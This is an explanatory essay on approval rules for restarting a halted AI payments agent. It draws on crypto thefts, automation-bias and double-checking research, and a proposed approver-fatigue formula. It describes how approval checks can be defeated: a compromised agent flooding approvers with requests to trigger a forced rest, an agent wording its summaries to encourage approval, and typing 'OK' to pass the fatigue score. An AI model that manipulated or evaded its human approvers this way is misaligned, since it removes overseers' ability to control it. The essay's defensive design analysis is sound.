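The first explanations of the Bybit theft were also incomplete. On the day it happened, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to malware on the computers used to manage the exchange's wallets. Safe's early investigation found no sign of unauthorised access to its own systems. The company later traced the attack to the laptop of one of its developers, where the thieves had deleted their malware and the record of their commands. Approvers who rely on an early all-clear after a suspected theft may restart an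 agent while the thief still has a way in.

### Nine signers, two organisations: Ronin

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* puts the 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge at $625 million. The bridge moved money between the blockchain of the game *Axie Infinity* and other blockchains, and it paid out only when five of nine validators signed. Validators are servers that approve transactions, so the signatures came from machines, and the people who ran them did not review each payment.

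Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine. The Axie DAO, a separate organisation, had temporarily allowed it to sign for a fifth. That arrangement ended, but nobody removed the permission, so thieves who broke into Sky Mavis could produce all five signatures.

The thieves needed to break into only one company, so the chance of a single successful break-in was more relevant than the formula's result for a five-of-nine rule. If each signer has a 2% risk and thefts are independent, the formula gives a less than one-in-a-million chance of losing five.

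A business can let one person control several votes without noticing. A director who gives an assistant access to an approval account lets the assistant cast the director's vote. If the assistant has this access for two approvers, a thief who takes over the assistant's computer can cast two votes. An administrator who can reset any approver's login can potentially cast all of them. The company should therefore count the people and systems able to produce a signature, as well as the names on the approver list.

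One fault can also compromise several approvers if they use identical equipment. TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* describes a fault in some Coldcard devices, which store the keys to people's bitcoin. A software error from March 2021 left some keys with as few as 40 bits of randomness instead of the 128 bits of a secure key. Forty bits gives about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. From 30 July 2026, thieves took about $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses without needing to touch the devices. Coldcards aren't login keys, but a company that gave every approver the same model of login key would run the same kind of risk.

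None of these cases shows how often shared causes defeat a quorum. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* reports that attacks on companies' infrastructure and operations made up about 15% of cryptocurrency thefts in the first half of 2026 but about 76% of the money lost. Two thefts that TRM links to North Korea took about $577 million of the $972 million stolen, so that 76% could be very different in another half-year. An ordinary company's payments agent will also attract less determined thieves than an exchange does.

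### From one engineer's computer to another: Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) gives the exchange's own account of how the thieves got in.

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered program while trying to set up an AI coding tool. The security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials. But the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and who the engineer worked with. In September they approached another employee with a fake job and persuaded him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to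 take control of two wallet engineers' machines. Nine days later they ran the script that began the theft. According to *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026), they worked from one wallet engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the other.

It is unclear whether Binance required several people to approve such payments. The stolen money was in hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw at any hour. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges set these wallets up to pay without a human in the loop. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* describes a signing system that checks each request against internal policies before it signs. It also reports Binance's statement that the permission used to empty its main Ethereum wallet did not go through the normal approvals, but it doesn't give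 the number of people those approvals involved. The theft therefore doesn't show that a quorum failed or that one would have worked.

The Binance theft shows how an attacker can go around an approval rule. In its first statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, Binance reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The analysis firm TRM Labs concluded that the exchange's own signing system had signed the thieves' transactions. If an engineer can install software on the server that clears halts, a thief with that engineer's login may be able to restart the payments agent without any approvals. The company has to protect that server at least as carefully as the approvers.

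Thefts are also less independent if a thief can use one colleague's computer to break into another's, even without a shared website or a faulty device. Suppose again that each of three people has a 2% chance of a thief taking over their computer, and that the thief then has a 30% chance of getting directly from it into each of the others. The risk under a two-of-three rule is about 3.1%. A sole owner's risk also rises, to about 3.2%, because the thief may reach the owner through either colleague. With these invented figures, the quorum is only slightly safer than a sole owner. It would regain its advantage if the approvers used devices that colleagues' computers couldn't reach, or if each approval required the person to touch a physical key.

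### What a stolen key leaves behind

Changing the owner's key after a theft may not end the thief's access. The Binance thieves used an Ethereum feature, introduced in 2025, that lets a wallet authorise a program to act on its behalf. They obtained that authorisation for the main wallet at about 8:20 p.m. and moved roughly $2.5 billion three and a half minutes later. Binance could turn off withdrawals, but The Straits Times' *Hackers paid US$15 to drain US$2.5b from Binance in one hit* explains that this did not cancel the authorisation, because it was recorded on Ethereum itself. According to Donnelly, changing the keys would not have cancelled it either. The thieves kept collecting new deposits without needing another signature until Binance revoked the authorisation at 12:10 a.m.

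A thief who has had the owner's credential for an hour could have registered a second device, named a new deputy, scheduled a restart for Sunday, or set the owner's email to forward alerts to another address. Each of these changes can remain in effect after the credential is replaced. Before the new credential can be used to clear the halt, somebody should list everything authorised with the old one since it was last known to be in the owner's hands, and the owner should confirm or cancel each item.

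This work takes time, and a company can plan most of it in advance. TRM's advice after the Binance theft, reported by Crypto Valley Journal, included preparing and testing a process for revoking permissions and approving its use beforehand. A company with a payments agent could rehearse this process by simulating the theft of the owner's key.

### How a sole owner can protect the credential

A company that prefers sole authority can make the owner's credential much harder to steal or misuse. Four defences are useful against different attacks.

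**Hardware keys.** A phishing attack uses a fake website or message to trick someone into giving up a password or one-time code. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or sits inside a phone, replaces both with a digital signature. When the owner registers the device with the restart system, the device creates a pair of linked keys and gives the system only the public one. To approve a restart, the owner touches the device and enters a PIN or uses a fingerprint, and the device signs a message with its private key. The browser includes the website's address in that message, so the real system rejects a signature made on a fake site.

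Schrock builds on WebAuthn, the web standard for security keys. In an ordinary login the key signs a random number, but in Schrock's scheme it signs the fingerprint of the approval record, so the signature can't open a general session. The attack on Safe succeeded with sessions the developer had already opened, so a restart should need a fresh touch of the key, even if the owner logged in a minute earlier.

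However, most of these keys have no screen, so malware on the owner's computer could display a harmless request and send the key a different one. The company must also close easier routes for a thief, such as a help desk that lets callers in with a code sent by text message when they say they have lost the key.

The company can require the owner to confirm the restart through a second device or network that doesn't depend on the one that received the request. If the owner approves on a laptop, a separate phone could show the incident number, the agent's limits and the pending transfers, using data that didn't pass through the laptop. This would have helped against the kind of deception that fooled Bybit's signers.

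Staff can also call the owner, using a number the company recorded long before the halt. They should not rely on an incoming call, because anyone who knows whom to ask for can make one. Seeing a face is also weak evidence, since the Binance employee who fell for the fake job had met the supposed chief executive online. Email is a poor choice when the payments agent can read the owner's inbox, because a thief who has taken over the agent can read it too. If one phone receives the call, displays the request and stores the key, a thief who gets the phone can pass all three checks.

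After the owner approves a restart, the system could notify the finance director and the head of security, then wait 30 minutes so that either can stop it if they recognise that the request is false. If there were an 80% chance that one of them would spot a thief's restart in time, the risk from stolen credentials would fall from 2% to 0.4%. Each genuine restart would take half an hour longer.

At 4 a.m. both may be asleep, and 80% would be far too optimistic. The company could have a night-shift employee read the notices and call the owner about each one. A thief who controls the messaging system could also block the notices, so silence doesn't show that everyone agrees.

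Under a strict definition, this arrangement takes away the owner's sole authority, because a colleague can cancel a restart the owner has approved. The company can keep most of the owner's power by letting colleagues object only on the grounds that the request didn't come from the owner, and not because they disagree with the owner about the new supplier. Software can't verify a colleague's real reason, so the rule depends on their honesty. A quick call to the owner should settle any objection.

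Software can **split the owner's private key** between two devices, such as a laptop and a phone. The devices sign together without putting the whole key in one place, so a thief has to take over both. If each device has an independent 2% risk, the chance of losing both is 0.04%. Adding the same 0.5% common-cause risk as before makes the total about 0.54%, slightly lower than the 0.62% for two of three people.

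That comparison makes the split key look safer than it is. One person's devices often share a home network, a bag and a cloud account, so a single event is more likely to compromise several of them than it would be if three people in different places held the devices. The software can also have faults. In 2023, the security company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in some systems that split keys this way, which were used by more than 15 wallet providers and projects. South China Morning Post's *Vulnerabilities threatening funds on exchanges like Binance, Coinbase revealed* explains that an attacker who had infected one user's device could have recovered the whole key, in some cases after 16 transactions. Coinbase and ZenGo, both named in the article, had fixed the problem by the time it became public.

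Splitting a restart key across two devices protects the owner against the loss of one device. Even if the split works perfectly, the owner holds both devices and can approve a restart without the second person a quorum would require. The company therefore still depends entirely on the owner's honesty and freedom to refuse.

Together, these measures could bring a sole owner's risk of theft close to that of a quorum whose members have only passwords. A quorum whose members also have hardware keys would be safer than either. But if theft were the only worry, a company that found quorums slow could reasonably spend its money instead on better keys, a separate screen and a night-shift employee who calls the owner back.

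### Threats and dishonest owners

Better keys don't help when someone coerces the owner into using them. A criminal who threatens the owner's family can get a valid signature from the owner's device. The website address is correct, the fingerprint matches, and when the night shift calls back to check, the owner says everything is fine.

If a restart needs a second approver, a criminal has to threaten two people, which is harder when they live and work in different places. Keeping the approvers' names out of public documents also helps, since the Binance attackers used what they had learned about an engineer's colleagues.

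A sole owner has weaker options. A delay before the restart forces the criminal to hold the owner for longer and gives others time to notice. The company could provide a duress code, a second PIN that seems to work normally but silently calls for help. The screen would show the agent as restarted while the payment system kept blocking its transfers. A criminal who waits for the money to arrive will discover the deception, which could put the owner in greater danger. The company should therefore ask the police or a specialist before relying on a duress code.

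The owner may also be the criminal. Suppose the owner created the new supplier, and the accounts belong to a friend. The automatic rule interrupts the theft at 2 a.m. At 8 a.m. the owner records the halt as a false alarm and restarts the agent. Under sole authority, nobody else has to agree. A hardware key makes it easier to prove afterwards who restarted the agent, which will deter some people, but not an owner who plans to be abroad before anyone investigates.

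A signed record deters insiders better than it deters thieves. Schrock describes the named signatures of a quorum as both a deterrent and a tool for auditors, since colluding approvers leave evidence against themselves. But when a thief signs with a stolen credential, the signature implicates the credential's owner. Investigators should check where the owner and their devices were before treating the signature as proof that the owner approved the restart.

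With a second approver, a dishonest owner has to recruit a colleague or deceive one. Recruiting is risky because the colleague may report the owner. It is easier if the owner chooses the second approver or is that person's boss, so somebody outside the owner's department should choose the approver. Deceiving a colleague may be easier than recruiting one, because the owner knows more about the suppliers than anyone else and can produce a forged contract. The second approver should therefore confirm the supplier's bank details using contact information that didn't come from the owner.

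Each added approver is also another person who may be dishonest. If a single rejection ends a request, a resentful head of security can keep the agent halted for days by claiming to have doubts. The company can discourage this by requiring written reasons and letting a senior manager review repeated rejections. The manager should be able to replace the approver but not to approve the restart alone, because then one person's credential would again be enough.

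A very small firm may have no suitable colleague to ask. It can have its outside accountant read the restart log each month, which limits how long an owner can hide a theft but won't prevent one. It can also ask its bank to cap daily payments.

A daily limit on the restarted agent applies equally whether a thief, a frightened owner or a dishonest one restarted it. In *Binance hack reveals crypto's uphill battle against hackers* (2026), Jonathan Alexander of the security company OpenZeppelin asks why exchanges lack internal safeguards and circuit breakers that would stop someone who has broken into an engineer's computer from moving assets. A circuit breaker here is an automatic rule that blocks unusual payments, similar to the one that halted the payments agent. The company must ensure that the credential that restarts the agent can't also raise the daily limit.

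## Whether a second approver improves the decision

A second approver makes it harder for a thief to restart the payments agent. Whether two honest people also decide better than one is a separate question. Supporters of multi-party approval expect the second person to catch what the first one missed. Sceptics expect each person to rely on the other, so that both may approve a restart that only one of them, or neither, has properly checked.

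Suppose a fault is still in the agent, and an owner who inspects it alone would miss the fault 20% of the time. With two approvers, the faulty agent restarts only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If a single owner misses 20% of faults, adding a second approver who is equally careful and makes unrelated mistakes reduces the share missed to 4% (20% × 20%). If the second approver always goes along with the first, the share stays at 20%. A second approver can also make the decision worse, because an owner who expects a colleague to check might take less care. If the owner then misses 30% of faults and the colleague goes along with 80% of those mistakes, a faulty agent restarts in 24% of cases.

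A second approver also makes it more likely that a safe agent stays halted. If each person independently refuses 10% of safe restarts, and either can block one, together they will block 19%. That is often acceptable, but less so when staff are waiting for wages.

The closest evidence on how much people rely on each other comes from flight simulators, hospital wards and a simulated railway.

### Two people and one automated aid

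Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports instead of checking other information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. For example, the owner of the payments agent could overlook a forged supplier because the dashboard shows no warning. In a commission error, someone follows the aid's instruction although better information contradicts it. The owner could clear the halt because the dashboard recommends it, even though the bank's records show that something is wrong.

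Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes experiments in which students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and an automated aid signaled when to press a button. The students knew that the map and gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

The first experiment had 80 participants. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others. An approver who ignored the dashboard would probably do worse too.

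The second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure, and Skitka (2000) reported the same result in *Automation bias and errors*.

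The researchers also varied the training. They told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Participants could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Participants had to check the aid | 3.31 |
| Participants learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

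Only the third kind of training clearly reduced commission errors, and none of the three reduced omission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no effect, so adding a box marked "I have checked the logs" to a restart form is unlikely to help much. Showing approvers how a dashboard can mislead them would probably help more, though they could still miss a fault that the dashboard doesn't display.

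The experiment is only a partial test of a second approver. The participants were students, both members of a pair looked at the same screen, and the second had distracting work and couldn't stop the first from pressing a button. The second member was therefore more like a busy colleague watching the owner than an approver with a veto. A parallel simulator study found automation errors among two-person crews of real pilots, but it had no solo pilots to compare them with.

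### When people count on each other

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. *Automation* cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

Loafing also occurs when people supervise machines. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the job with a partner and expected only the team to be evaluated checked less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' results combined, the pairs did no better than one person. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people working alone, so their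 teams found more failures than one person did.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* similarly reports that participants who knew a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less and were more likely to miss surprising failures. Telling them that the researchers would track each person's performance reduced the effect.

One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

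The other listeners were recordings. If they had been real people acting independently at the same rates, the chance that at least one would get help would have been 1 − 0.38², or about 86%, with two listeners, and 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, with five. Both are almost the same as the 85% for a single listener, so the extra people would only have made up for each person's lower chance of getting help.

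Later research suggests that bystanders in real emergencies help more often than this. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

A rule that lets any approver block a restart works similarly, because one alert person is enough. But everyone near a street fight can see it, while a fault that remains in a halted agent may be visible only to someone who opens the transfer records. Restart approvers are therefore more like the people monitoring automation, who had to look for trouble before they could react to it.

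People can also shift responsibility onto software. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. If an owner and a finance director each assume the dashboard would have caught any fault, both may skip the inspection, even if neither is relying on the other.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose from the original order without knowing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the second nurse knows that answer, for example because the first has asked, "That's five millilitres, isn't it?"

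Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review that discusses their results, nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Primed checks, in which one nurse gives the other information that may influence the check, were common and were no better than a single nurse at reducing errors or their severity. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

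The study included so few independent checks that it provides little evidence of how well they work. But Westbrook and colleagues did find fewer and less serious errors when nurses did a double-check that the hospital didn't require. This may be because more careful nurses ask for extra checks, or because nurses ask for one when a dose looks odd. In either case, a second opinion may be more useful when someone wants it than when a rule requires it.

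*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's units, helps explain why checks lose their independence. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. Primed checking was a quick way to get both signatures, but the researchers called it "performative at best". Nurses had too little time and too few colleagues, and some saw no point in rechecking a familiar medicine for a familiar patient.

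The wider evidence on double-checking is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed thirteen studies, only three of them randomised trials, and found too little evidence to say that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies that compared single with double checking didn't establish whether the second check was independent, so the review can't show whether independent checks help.

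An older comparison did favour two people, with 2.12 errors per thousand medicines under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. The difference is about one error for every 1,160 medicines. If each check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook and colleagues measured, preventing one error would require about 124 hours of double-checking. The error rates and the checking time come from different studies, so this estimate is rough, but it explains why researchers doubt that hospitals should double-check everything.

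*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together.

Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. Approving a restart involves both kinds of work, such as matching an account number to an invoice and analysing whether a forged email explains all the strange transfers. Approvers should therefore expect to make more mistakes about the cause of a halt than about account numbers, and allow more time to determine the cause.

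### Which kinds of accountability help

The monitoring experiments suggest that people check more carefully when they expect someone to assess their individual work. This seems to favour a sole owner, who can't blame a second approver. But a company can hold each of two approvers accountable, and accountability doesn't always improve decisions.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want an accurate answer, care more about how people reached it than about a particular outcome, and have a legitimate reason for asking. People tend to move towards what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to look for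 reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves.

The owner of the payments agent is often accountable in the wrong way, because the owner knows the manager wants a quick restart. If the manager asks for an explanation only after something goes wrong, the owner will have to defend a decision that can't be changed. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite similar findings from earlier work that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating what someone else prefers can make decisions worse.

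Experiments on whether accountability reduces errors with automated aids have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that students made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect in a similar experiment with professional pilots in airline-style simulations. Pilots who said they felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

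In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid to tell friends from enemies in a simulated battle. The aid was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their decisions.

A company could tell both approvers of a restart in advance that an internal auditor will ask each of them separately what they checked and why it convinced them. The auditor should do this after good restarts as well as bad ones. If questions come only after a loss, approvers will learn that nobody minds a careless restart if it turns out well. Judging approvers on what they checked rather than on the result also makes it less likely that one becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for a fault that nobody could have seen.

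### Approval fatigue

People may not read frequent requests, as Schrock warns. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Most requests to edit a file or run a test probably deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It also doesn't show how many harmful requests they approve, which would be more revealing. But when people approve nearly every request, they have little reason to expect that reading the next one will change their answer.

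Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, another Internet-Draft, proposes software that would detect tired approvers and make them rest. Before accepting an approval, it calculates a readiness score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.25L + 0.20V + 0.20R + 0.20T + 0.15E

Each component also runs from 0 to 1, and a company can adjust the weights within limits.

- L compares response times with the person's usual speed that session, and falls to 0 below three seconds.
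- V measures how varied the recent decisions are, and falls to 0 after ten identical ones in a row.
- R is the share of recommended written explanations that the approver has supplied.
- T falls as the working session gets longer.
- E falls with signs of strain, such as erratic response times.

By default, the fatigue rule takes effect when a person's score is below 0.40 and the software detects at least one other sign of haste. These signs are speeding up by more than 60% over the last five approvals, approving three requests in a row in under ten seconds each, and explaining fewer than a tenth of the approvals for which the software recommends an explanation. The software then refuses that person's approvals for 30 minutes, or for another period the company chooses, from ten minutes to a day. Afterwards, it presents the waiting requests again.

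Sato gives a hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that asks for 47 confirmations in 90 minutes. By the fortieth approval, the approver's response time has fallen from 45 seconds to less than three, and the software imposes a 30-minute rest.

The formula would be much less useful for restarts. The table compares the purchasing approver with someone who approves a single restart in two seconds. Both are assumed to be early in their working session, give no written explanation and show no signs of strain.

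| Component and its weight | Fortieth purchase approved | Single restart approved in two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Response time (0.25) | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of decisions (0.20) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Written explanations (0.20) | 0 | 0 |
| Time worked (0.20) | 1 | 1 |
| Absence of strain (0.15) | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **0.35** | **0.53** |

The purchasing approver has to rest, but the software accepts the restart. By default it would log a warning, because the score is below 0.55. Like the monitoring that IMDA suggests for reviewers, the rule needs many decisions to work. The purchasing approver could also easily defeat it by typing "OK" as the explanation each time, which would raise the score to 0.55 and allow the approvals to continue.

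An attacker could exploit the rule by making a compromised agent flood the approver with trivial requests, forcing a rest just when a legitimate request arrives. Sato's draft tries to prevent this. If more than 40% of the requests that lowered the score came from one agent session in the previous 15 minutes, the software raises an alarm instead of imposing a rest.

Schrock suggests a measure better suited to rare decisions. The system would record when it sent each approver the request, when they first opened it and when they signed. A company could then refuse to count an approval that came too quickly. A ten-minute minimum would rule out the two-second restart, but an approver could still open the request, wait and sign without reviewing anything. The company should therefore also ask for a finding that the approver could get only from the records, such as the amount of the largest blocked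 transfer.

### How much of this applies to restarts

Approval fatigue is the least relevant of these findings. If the payments agent halts twice a year, restart requests won't wear out its approvers, though they may be tired if it halts at 4 a.m. A more likely problem is lack of practice. Unlike a nurse who gives medicines every day and knows what a normal dose looks like, a finance director may never have seen the agent's transfer log.

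Social loafing is somewhat more relevant, although the experiments involved long, repetitive tasks in which nobody would notice one missed check. A restart is a single decision with each approver's name on it, which should encourage more care. But approvers may still divide the work without saying so. The finance director may assume the owner has examined the agent, while the owner assumes the director has called the supplier.

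Priming is the most serious concern because the usual way of asking for a second approval causes it. For example, the owner might call the director at 5 a.m. and say, "It's a false alarm, just a new supplier. Can you approve it?" The director then knows the owner's answer, the reason for it, and that refusing will cause trouble. The hospital and railway results give good reason to think such an approval adds little.

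Cost favours a second approver for restarts. Double-checking thousands of routine doses takes a lot of time for each error prevented, but a company restarts a halted agent only occasionally. If half an hour of the director's time costs $50, and restarting a faulty agent would lose $200,000, the check pays for itself if it prevents one bad restart in every 4,000 checks. If waiting until 8 a.m. for the director adds $2,000 in late fees, it has to prevent one in about every 100. These sums leave out the safe restarts that the director might wrongly refuse, but they suggest that even a moderately good check is worthwhile when the second approver is available and the potential loss is large.

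### What makes a second check useful

The second approver should answer the same question as the first using separate evidence. To find out whether the new supplier is genuine, the owner might look for the contract while the director calls the supplier on a number from an older record. A shared dashboard could mislead them both, as a shared website misled Bybit's signers.

Neither approver should start from the agent's own account of what happened. An agent could describe the request in a way that encourages approval, even without intending to deceive. Under Sato's draft, the software would replace urgent or one-sided wording in the agent's summaries with neutral text. This would remove some of the pressure to approve, but a neutral summary can still omit the transfer that matters, so approvers need to see the records.

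Each person should also **write down their judgement before seeing the other's**. It can be as brief as "restart", "don't restart" or "can't tell", with the main reason. The software should hide the first answer until it has received the second. Discussion afterwards is useful because one person may know something the other doesn't, but with both opinions already on record, anyone who changes theirs would have to do so openly.

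This conflicts with Schrock's advice to show later approvers what earlier ones decided. A company can do both if it first collects each approver's independent judgement, then shows them all to everyone before anyone signs.

In Schrock's ordered mode, the director's turn comes only after the owner has signed, so the director can tell from the request that the owner approved, even if the owner's comments are hidden. The approvers therefore have to record their judgements, without seeing each other's, before the ordered signing begins.

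The second approver must **really be free to refuse**. None of these experiments tested this directly, but it follows from the formula at the start of the section. If the director must sign whenever the owner does, the chance that the director lets the owner's mistake through is 100%, however carefully the director inspects the agent. A refusal shouldn't require more paperwork than an approval, and the person who wants the payments to resume shouldn't decide the director's bonus.

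For the payments agent, the procedure could work like this:

1. The system sends the owner and the director the same list of blocked transfers, without a recommendation.
2. They investigate separately. The owner checks the contract and the agent's instructions, while the director contacts the supplier and the bank.
3. Each submits a judgement, and the system reveals both together.
4. If they disagree, or either answers "can't tell", the agent stays halted while they look for the missing fact.
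5. If they agree to restart it, both sign the detailed approval, including the agent's permissions and time limits.

This takes longer than getting two signatures, and it needs two people who understand the problem. A company with only one such person may get more from giving that person better evidence than from adding a colleague who doesn't understand the problem well enough to object.

The company can test the arrangement in rehearsals by planting a fault in a copy of the agent. It tells some second approvers that the owner has already approved the restart, and doesn't tell the others. If the first group misses the fault much more often, its approvers are following the owner's answer instead of checking the agent. A few rehearsals won't measure this effect precisely, but they can show whether anyone is willing to refuse a restart.

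## When the people who can restart are unreachable

Two approvers can't make their separate checks at 5 a.m. if neither answers the phone, and a sole owner may not answer either. The payments agent then stays halted even if it is safe. A company should estimate what such a halt would cost before it writes a restart rule, because that cost limits how much delay the rule can reasonably impose.

### What staying halted costs

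An agent that drafts internal reports can stay halted overnight with little disruption, since the people who use the drafts are asleep too. Its company could require three approvals and a full inspection before a restart. Other halts do little harm at first but more as they continue. One of Sato's hypothetical agents moves patients on to their next cycle of chemotherapy. An hour's delay would hardly matter, but a delay of several days might harm a patient.

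A failure in British air traffic control shows how the disruption from a halt can increase suddenly. NATS, the company that controls most UK air traffic, uses software to process flight plans. At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, the software stopped itself because it couldn't interpret one of the plans. NATS already had flight data for the next four hours, so it could wait until 11 a.m. before limiting traffic to 360 flights an hour, about three-quarters of demand. As the stored data went out of date, NATS cut the limit to 60 and then, at 1 p.m., to 30. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

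An extra hour spent on approvals would have done very little harm if engineers had found the fault by 9 a.m., but at 1 p.m. it would have held back several hundred flights. Nobody reported a safety incident, but the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, most of it borne by airlines.

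The harm from waiting also depends on the situation the halt creates. In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dead traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the blackout produced so many requests at once that staff fell behind. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Like a halted agent, the cars were stuck until a human answered, although nobody had pressed an emergency stop.

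### The chance that nobody answers

Suppose that each person has a 10% chance of being unreachable in the hour after a halt, and that these absences are independent. A sole owner's absence then blocks 10% of restarts. If the owner and a colleague must both approve, either absence is enough, so the figure rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Under a two-of-three rule, at least two people have to be missing:

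3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If the owner has a deputy and each may act alone, only a double absence blocks the restart, which happens 1% of the time.

The table compares these figures with the theft risks from the earlier formula, using a 2% chance per year that any one person's credentials are stolen. Because the absence risk is per halt and the theft risk is per year, the last two columns convert both to dollars, based on two halts a year and a $200,000 loss whenever a thief has enough credentials to restart the agent.

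| Who can restart the agent | Blocked by absence | Risk of theft | Expected yearly loss if a blocked restart costs $2,000 | If it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sole owner | 10% | 2% | $4,400 | $14,000 |
| The owner and a colleague together | 19% | 0.04% | $840 | $19,100 |
| All three together | 27% | 0.0008% | $1,090 | $27,100 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | $350 | $3,000 |
| The owner or a deputy, each alone | 1% | 4% | $7,960 | $8,900 |

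Having a deputy means someone is almost always available to restart the agent, but it doubles the theft risk. With these invented figures, having a deputy is better than a two-of-three rule only if each blocked restart costs more than about $210,000.

Requiring two of three approvers is better than having a sole owner on both counts, so the case for a sole owner needs a different argument. It might be that one person should answer for the restart, that the owner judges the agent better than a group would, that common causes of failure cancel much of the quorum's advantage, or that the company doesn't have three people who understand the agent.

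A two-of-three quorum is blocked more often than a sole owner if each person is unreachable more than half the time. At exactly half, both are blocked equally often. At 2 a.m., three colleagues who aren't on call might each be unreachable 60% of the time, which would block 65% of restarts under a two-of-three rule. A sole owner who is paid to keep a phone on might be unreachable only 10% of the time. A quorum therefore needs several people on call to work at night.

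Absences can also share a cause. If there is a 5% chance that something like a phone network failure cuts off everyone, the sole owner's figure rises to 14.5% and the two-of-three figure to 7.7%. The quorum's figure is still lower, but its relative advantage is much smaller.

Requiring everyone to approve is the most fragile rule. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) describes an association of professional cryptographers that split the key to its election results among three trustees. The software needed all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to hold the election again. It then switched to requiring only two of the three parts, which heise online's *WTF* describes as a slight weakening of security. Nobody could recover the votes from the first election, but a company that loses an approver's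 key can register a new one.

### Deputies

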